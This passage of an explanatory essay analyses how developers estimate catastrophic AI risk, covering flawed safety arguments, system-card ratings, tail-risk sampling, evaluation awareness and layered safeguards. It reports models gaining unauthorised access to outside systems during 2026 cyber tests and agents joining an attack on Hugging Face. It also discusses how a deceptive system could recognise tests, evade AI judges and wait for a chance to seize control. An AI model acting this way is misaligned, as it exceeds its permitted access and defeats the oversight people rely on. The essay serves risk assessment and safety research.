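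Ord and colleagues then asked how strong the collider's safety argument would have to be. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the argument was flawed and disaster followed could be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

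This criticism may be too hard on the physicists. One assurance about black holes proved wrong and CERN abandoned another, yet the collider has run for years without destroying the Earth. The conclusion that it was safe is probably true even though the argument for it was unsound, because a disaster would require black holes to form, survive and grow quickly without the same thing visibly happening to stars. The Earth's survival doesn't settle the matter, though, because a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening would almost always fail to occur, and Tegmark and Bostrom's point about observers also applies.

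### Can the doubt be reduced?

Ord and colleagues argue that a possible flaw in an assessment should raise an extremely low risk estimate, though they accept the objection that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any probability that someone might assign after finding a flaw would be higher. By the same reasoning, someone whose argument implies that catastrophe is 99% certain should lower that figure if the argument might be wrong.

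Ord and colleagues accept another objection, that the doubt never disappears because every new argument might be flawed too. But the doubt can shrink. Suppose a second argument supports the same conclusion without relying on the first, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, the flaw term falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

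In rough outline, Giddings and Mangano's paper gives three arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails. The first is that black holes would decay. The second is that stable black holes could be dangerous on Earth without leaving a trace elsewhere in space only if they shed their electric charge, and the physics that kept them stable would probably also prevent that. The third is that if they were stable and did shed their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or they would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.

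The improvement depends heavily on the two arguments being independent. If both require the same assumption, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, there is at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. That is a hundred times the result of multiplying their separate chances of failure.

Critics also worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects dropping a pencil to catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. That reply works for pencils, but it extends to AI only if the routes from capability to catastrophe are just as far-fetched, which people dispute.

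The paper also applies the formula to its own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and that people should take reported risks at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would rise to about one in 10 million (0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million).

### Applying the formula to a superintelligence

In the opening example, the catastrophe dominated at any yearly chance above 1 in 8 million. Suppose a developer reports a yearly chance of 1 in a billion, far below that threshold, but the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Whether the catastrophe dominates then depends on how dangerous the system would be if the argument were flawed.

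| Yearly chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 1,100 | 7.2 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million | about 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million | 16 |

The tail dominates if the chance in the first column is above about 1 in 8,000. MIRI's researchers would presumably choose a value near the top row, while a person who thinks capability brings little power might choose the bottom one. The formula can't settle which choice is right, but it shows that a developer must defend two claims, that its safety argument is probably sound and that the system would probably be harmless even if the argument were not. The second claim is plausible for a weak system and much harder to defend for a superintelligence.

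### What "low" means in a system card

AI companies assess their own models, and Anthropic states the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

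System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, contain shorter judgements of the same kind. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations", which is close to an explicit statement of P(X|A). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk, and argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. Any error in the assessment of Fable 5 would therefore carry over to Opus 5.

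Anthropic then changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, it kept the rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and referred readers to its August risk report for the reasoning.

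That document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is in effect a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. (Whether regulators should require one is a separate question.) Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. They include:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing.
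- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- The company has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with several lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. These resemble the multiple arguments that Ord and colleagues recommend, but they are not fully independent. A clean record and a clean test result are both reassuring only if models can't hide misbehaviour, so both would be much weaker evidence if the claim about covert capabilities were false. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its assessment. The claim that Anthropic has considered enough threats is even harder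 to check, because it concerns threats nobody has thought of.

Some of the reasons for trusting a safety assessment will also weaken as models improve. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason to think it could not undermine its own assessment. A superintelligence would by definition not have that limitation.

A second opinion helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The August report includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent evidence about whether Claude models conceal things. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that AI systems which assess other models have themselves misbehaved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. METR's opinion is stronger evidence. METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed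 that the risk was low, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The most recent rating, for Claude Mythos 5.2, is again "low". Anthropic announced the model on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's inner workings. Research into the inner workings could provide a relatively independent check because it doesn't rely only on what the model chooses to do. Anthropic also found that the model suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

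In the thezvi post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the same blogger tentatively agrees that the risk is low but describes the company's risk ratings as "a function of vibes". Because the ratings have no numbers, a reader cannot put them into the formula or tell how large the change from "very low" to "low" was.

### A false assumption about isolation

Developers give a model practice targets to test whether it can break into computers. The safety argument for such a test is that the model can't reach anything real, so it can't do any real damage. That assumption proved false at two leading companies in 2026.

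In incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 and September 9, four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to IBTimes UK's report on the company's filing. A configuration error by the outside partner running the tests had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions indicated that they were not. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one of them a model accessed someone's personal information. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests in the July disclosure dated back to April, so at least three months passed before the public heard about the earliest ones. During that time, Anthropic published its "very low" ratings for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the latter six days before the July disclosure.

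METR's investigation of a larger incident at OpenAI, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

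In Ord and colleagues' terms, these were failures of the model, because the testers' picture of the setup left out a connection that existed. Explaining them requires no new physics, and there may have been no mistake in the arithmetic. Anthropic's case also resembles the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, because the error arose where one organisation relied on another's work.

The models' own restraint might have been a second line of defence, but the same mistake may have weakened it. A model told that it is offline has some reason to treat every target as part of the exercise. Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. In a letter to Congress quoted by thezvi, the company also said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but it later walked the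 letter back.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes further, less serious cases, some involving US government websites, and reports that those identified so far had minimal real-world impact. Safeguards other than isolation can also fail unnoticed. A blogger's review of the August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, and the gap's disclosure contributed to a higher risk rating for chemical and biological weapons.

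These incidents show that experts can miss false assumptions in safety arguments for AI, sometimes for months. Estimating how often this happens would require knowing how many similar arguments held up. The incidents are also weak evidence of how likely a flaw is to lead to catastrophe, since the models involved were far from superintelligent and people could still stop them. *Probing the Improbable* recommends checking an assessment's predictions against smaller and more common failures. Anthropic did something similar when it raised its rating after the disclosures.

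### Whether proof could close the gap

Mathematical proof might seem to offer a way out, because a valid proof leaves no room for bad luck. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that a proof of safety is impossible in principle. They rely on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer this question correctly for every program and input. The argument then goes as follows:

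1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always says correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program that cannot affect the outside world, and build a larger program that runs it to the end and then does something harmful.
3. The larger program harms people if, and only if, the original program finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the larger program therefore reveals whether the original one finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

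The proof is sound, but it rules out a checker that does more than safety requires. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to run otherwise. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. Such a checker would block many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one.

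The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, but accepts that people can verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to identifying "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. No general procedure can identify them all, and in 2016 nobody knew whether the best known five-state program could be beaten. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it could not, and a computer checked the proof.

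Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers already use formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, in areas such as train scheduling, but argue that it cannot work for a superintelligence, which would have to run arbitrary programs and take the state of the whole world as its input. For a machine like that, the theorem does apply to the individual design, because no procedure could separate all its harmless inputs from its harmful ones. But they assume that a superintelligence must be like that. Its developers might restrict what it can run and which actions it can take. This would make it less useful, and nobody has shown how useful it would remain.

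Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy still concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never 100% safe, and that where existential risks are concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". That last claim does not hold if risk is measured by expected loss. Reducing the yearly chance of killing 8 billion people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million would save almost 8 million lives a year in expectation, though the system would still not be completely safe. Impossibility results support the claim that some risk remains, but do not show how much. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people confidently run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe.

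A proof would still leave most of the formula's second term in place. Computer checking can make errors of calculation extremely rare, but the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it relies on a particular definition of harm. If that description has a 1 in 100 chance of being inadequate, the whole argument has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, even if every step of the proof is correct. For example, a proof that an AI's software never opens a network connection would still hold if the AI sent radio signals by shuffling electrons, as Bostrom's does. Even if Anthropic's testing partner had proved that its software kept every model offline when correctly configured, the models would still have reached the internet.

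## Rare failures that testing misses

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe can run it many times and count its failures. This works well when failures are common, but if a failure is rare, the system may pass every test. The developers then have to decide how strongly those results suggest that the system is safe.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on a fixed fraction p of its inputs, and each test is an independent random draw from those inputs, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record can be taken as the p that makes this chance 5%. That is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million tests without a failure.

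Even a rate that low matters for a popular model. The last column below assumes a system that answers a billion requests a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. A record of 3,000 clean tests is no evidence that the system fails once in 1,000 times, so anyone arguing from tail dominance needs to estimate the risk some other way. But a developer can't use the same record to claim that the risk is below the bound. To show by testing alone that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below the opening example's break-even point of 1 in 8 million, developers would need about 24 million years of operation without a catastrophe, totaled across all copies of the system. A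 test realistic enough to count would also risk causing the catastrophe.

This limit also applies to ordinary software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, because the testing would take far too long. If an aircraft's control software must fail no more than once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

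The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also considered ways to avoid so much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they also need too much testing. Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that the versions will not all fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment can confirm that the versions fail independently when failure rates are this low.

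Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-high dependability in the same year. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and the software then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

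These limits apply to tests that record only whether a program passed or failed. With a neural network, researchers can also calculate how likely it was to give a different answer and inspect the computation that produced the one it gave.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* puts the problem in mathematical terms. Its example is a powerful AI assistant that suggests engineering plans and must never suggest one that would cause harm on a huge scale. The formulation has three parts:

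- M is the AI system, and M(x) is the action it suggests when it receives the input x.
- D is a distribution of inputs, which specifies how likely each input is.
- C is a catastrophe detector, which outputs 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 if it would not.

The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. "Catastrophic" here describes behaviour that must not happen even once in the real world. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is terrible but not catastrophic in this sense.

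Developers usually look for such behaviour with a red team, a group that tries to find inputs on which the system behaves badly. They then train the system until it behaves well on those inputs. The Center gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Users may try inputs the red team never considered. Some users may search for harmful inputs on purpose, with more resources than the red team had. And an intelligent system might avoid catastrophic behaviour whenever it suspects it is in training.

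If catastrophic inputs are rare enough, even a thorough red team may never find one. The Center therefore treats the red team as a random process for producing inputs and asks how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one, even if it never has.

Researchers might be able to estimate the probability of such a rare event from the network's internal structure. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it scores very high in 20 respects at once, and researchers find the internal feature behind each score. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by any practical amount of sampling. But the calculation depends heavily on independence. If one underlying feature produced all 20 scores, the chance would be 1 in 100.

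One systematic way to do this is to follow a whole distribution through the network. Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. Researchers could describe the inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, find the bell-shaped distribution that best fits the activations after the first layer, and repeat this for every layer. They could then use the final distribution to estimate the probability that the detector outputs 1.

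The Center thinks this version has fundamental flaws. Imagine a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a layer-by-layer estimate doesn't retain how the first answer was calculated, so it treats the two as independent coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. The method can also give weight to combinations of activations that no input could produce, which makes its estimates unreliable for a network that checks its own consistency.

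The researchers were still optimistic about methods of this general kind, but when they wrote, their experiments had not done better than importance sampling, an older statistical technique.

### Sampling from an unsafe version

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it once in 10. Researchers sample from the altered version and count each harmful answer as 1/1,000 of an answer, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. In 1,000 samples they would expect about 100 harmful answers, which count as 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by the 1,000 samples gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. If they took 1,000 samples from the original model instead, they would probably see no harmful answers.

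In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to five small, safety-trained open models. They made the unsafe versions by adjusting the models' internal activations. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates, and could measure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples.

They also showed that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. They gave the models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. When they took one answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. When they took 10,000 answers to each, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, a difference that the usual test of one answer per request had missed.

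Small changes in wording mattered even more. The researchers had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request to the model Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a 300-million-fold increase. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have missed this.

The lower figure is somewhat uncertain because the researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a rate of a few in a trillion. Importance sampling can also underestimate the failure rate if the altered version rarely fails in the way the original would. Angell and colleagues used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade such a judge. Their method also requires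 access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

### From one request to a hundred thousand

A deployed model receives many different requests, so developers also need to know how bad the worst of them will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict this from a small sample. They began with a request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a specified unwanted behaviour. This probability is usually above zero even for a request that the model nearly always refuses.

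Small risks add up over many requests. If 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. The researchers found that the overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a dangerous answer.

The researchers forecast the worst request using a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 1 in 100, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 1 in 10. The model would look very safe in the small sample, even though the trend was already present. In practice, the researchers fitted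 a line to the ten highest values in the sample and extended it.

They tested the method by asking models for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured probability. The typical error across all sample sizes was larger, about a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter most because they give developers false confidence.

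The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might give a medical or sales assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of how likely the model was to choose the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model would do when free to act.

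Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their sample, though they think the same line could be extended to billions of requests. Ten data points are a weak basis for extending it from 1,000 requests to a billion, which is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample.

Angell's team later used its own estimates to make a similar forecast. It measured the risk on 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests and predicted the highest risk among the rest fairly accurately. The remaining requests were again of the same kind as the measured ones.

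### Estimates depend on the inputs

All these results depend on what the Alignment Research Center calls D. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much. Its method, RareTrap, needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The paper looks at two kinds of wasteful behaviour: running on for at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeating the same text over and over.

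RareTrap estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In one test, the event was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The researchers began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies exceeded 878 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those replies to make a new set, and the longest tenth of the new replies exceeded 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 8,118. In the final set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The test used 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such reply.

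The random prompts came from the vocabulary of a smaller "surrogate" model, and the choice of surrogate changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B ran on in 54.5% of cases with prompts built from its own vocabulary and in 0.93% with prompts built from another model's. A model has a failure rate only relative to some set of inputs, so neither figure is its true rate. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They also claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked against direct sampling.

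A developer who reports a failure rate for a superintelligence would also have to show that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. If they do not, the safety argument has the kind of flaw that Ord and colleagues' formula accounts for, and more tests of the same sort would not fix it.

### Replaying real conversations

The obvious remedy is to test with real inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers remove identifying details from conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off at a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers take the same measurements on real traffic and compare them with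 their forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The analysis covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

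When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI could compare it with its usual collection of difficult prompts for forbidden content, where the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. This was partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as the previous model in many categories.

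The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

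Copying the environment is hardest when testing AI agents, which read files, run programs and contact other computers. If researchers let an unreleased agent act on live systems, the test could cause the harm they want to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of its own staff using coding agents. When the imitating model had access to the original records and code, an AI judge could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones.

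OpenAI still does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, much as importance sampling does. They accept that even this would fail if a new model had abilities that were never used in old conversations. This is a serious limitation for a superintelligence, because its new abilities would be the main reason to worry about it.

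### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how people oversee it.

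| Sign of evaluation awareness | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The top row measures what the model can detect when asked, so the high figures do not show that it noticed on its own every time. The separate copy also had easy clues, since many tests look like exam questions or ask for a file with a standard name. But the other two measures suggest that the model often thought about oversight without prompting. The researchers' graders judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. Anthropic's November finding about Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that newer models may be even more suspicious.

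If a model can recognise tests, its test record can be almost useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in about one test in a million. In real use, where it mistakes about 5% of conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about one conversation in 10,500, which is 95 times as often. The rule of three would give the developers a correct bound on the failure rate in tests, but they need to know the rate in real use. If the model recognised every test, they could learn nothing about its behaviour in real use from clean results, however many they had.

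Replaying real conversations makes tests much harder to distinguish from real use. The separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones, and the rates for the other two measures were also close. When testing for ordinary misbehaviour, developers can therefore remove most of the clues that reveal a test.

Testers cannot easily give a system an opportunity to seize control. A system that wanted control would have no reason to try for it while helping someone with a tax return, whether or not it thought the conversation was real. It might behave perfectly for years and act on the first day that it could succeed. Its behaviour depends on what it can achieve, so it has no fixed failure rate that testers could measure by sampling. Testers could try to stage an opportunity, but it would have to convince a system that, if superintelligent,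 understands the world better than they do. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that waits for somebody to solve a cryptographic puzzle. Testers who don't have the solution cannot create that input, even if they suspect what the system is waiting for.

OpenAI's measurements show that a current model, GPT-5.2, can tell most tests from real use, which is one of the abilities a model would need to wait for an opportunity in this way. Nothing in the measurements suggests that GPT-5.2 was doing so.

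### Telling deceptive systems from benign ones

The Alignment Research Center has a hopeful reply to much of this. Developers may not need an accurate failure rate if they can distinguish a benign system from a deceptive one, which pretends to be benign. A plan for a catastrophe is complicated, so a benign system would almost never produce one by accident. A deceptive system would sometimes produce one deliberately, and however good it was at recognising tests, it would probably mistake one for real use now and then. Its chance of acting catastrophically in a test would be tiny, but still far higher than a benign system's.

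As an invented example, suppose the chance is 1 in 10^40 for the benign system and 1 in a billion for the deceptive one. We could still tell them apart if an estimate were wrong by a factor of a million, so errors as large as those in Jones and colleagues' forecasts would hardly matter. The Center accepts that no practical computer can, in general, calculate such probabilities precisely, but that would hardly matter either.

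Looking inside the network for the cause of misbehavior would also help if the system misbehaved at random. Suppose it acted catastrophically on 1 input in 100 billion. If training involved a billion inputs, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Across a trillion inputs in later use, there would be about ten failures. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem, but looking inside the network might reveal it.

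The reply depends on having a good catastrophe detector, and nobody yet knows how to build one. The Center's basic idea is to have a weaker but trusted AI check each of the stronger system's actions, with extra time and the ability to question that system and run experiments. The weaker AI could miss most catastrophes and still be useful, since even a small chance of catching them would distinguish deceptive systems from benign ones. But if it could never recognise some catastrophes, and a deceptive system knew which, that system could choose one of those and appear benign. False alarms could be just as damaging, because if the detector wrongly flagged one harmless action in a million, those errors would far outnumber a deceptive system's one real slip in a billion.

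The missed opportunity is harder to deal with. If a deceptive system expects a particular input and the testers do not, their test distribution may leave it out, and the estimate will look reassuring even if the method is accurate. The Center concedes that its ideas for widening the distribution, such as adding noise to the training data, would not catch every case.

The Center hopes to solve this by basing the estimate on the same information the system has. A system's information about its future opportunities comes from training, so a parallel process with access to the same information might learn it too. Developers would start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update it with everything that went into making the real one. The Center had no working method when it proposed the idea, and it thought researchers were more likely to fail at the estimation than at specifying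 a catastrophe whose probability was worth estimating.

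## How failure rates combine across safeguards and over time

Developers usually use several safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. This is called defence in depth. Even if developers knew how often each safeguard failed, they would still have to work out how often all of them fail together and how the risk builds up over years of use.

### Safeguards in layers

People often picture defence in depth as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image that comes from the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a safeguard with holes in it, and an accident happens only if the holes line up.

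Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much combining safeguards can help. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. With ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, if any one is enough to prevent disaster and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

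Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. Several can fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from one cause that defeats all ten. That cause arises 1% of the time, so the whole set fails at least 1% of the time, even if developers add more safeguards with the same weakness.

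| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance if a tenth of failures share one cause | Chance if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% | 10% |

When the safeguards share a cause of failure, the first three provide almost all the benefit. If these failure rates were yearly and a joint failure killed 8 billion people, ten independent safeguards would leave an expected loss of about one death a year. The shared cause would raise the expected loss to 80 million deaths a year. A developer who multiplies failure rates to claim that the yearly chance of joint failure is below 1 in 8 million, the break-even point in the opening example, is also claiming that every cause able to defeat all the safeguards is rarer than that.

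Shared causes of failure also affect which safeguard is worth adding. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. In the example, adding a safeguard that fails 20% of the time, independently of the shared cause, would lower the 1% floor to 0.2%. Adding one that fails only 1% of the time, but always when the shared cause arises, would leave the floor at 1%.

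A shared weakness need not defeat every safeguard. If the dangerous condition arises 1% of the time, and each of ten safeguards then independently has an even chance of holding, all ten fail in 1 of every 1,024 such cases. The overall chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 100,000. So knowing that safeguards share a weakness is not enough to calculate the floor.

### Seven techniques and their weaknesses

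Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for giving AI systems acceptable goals or behaviour:

- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
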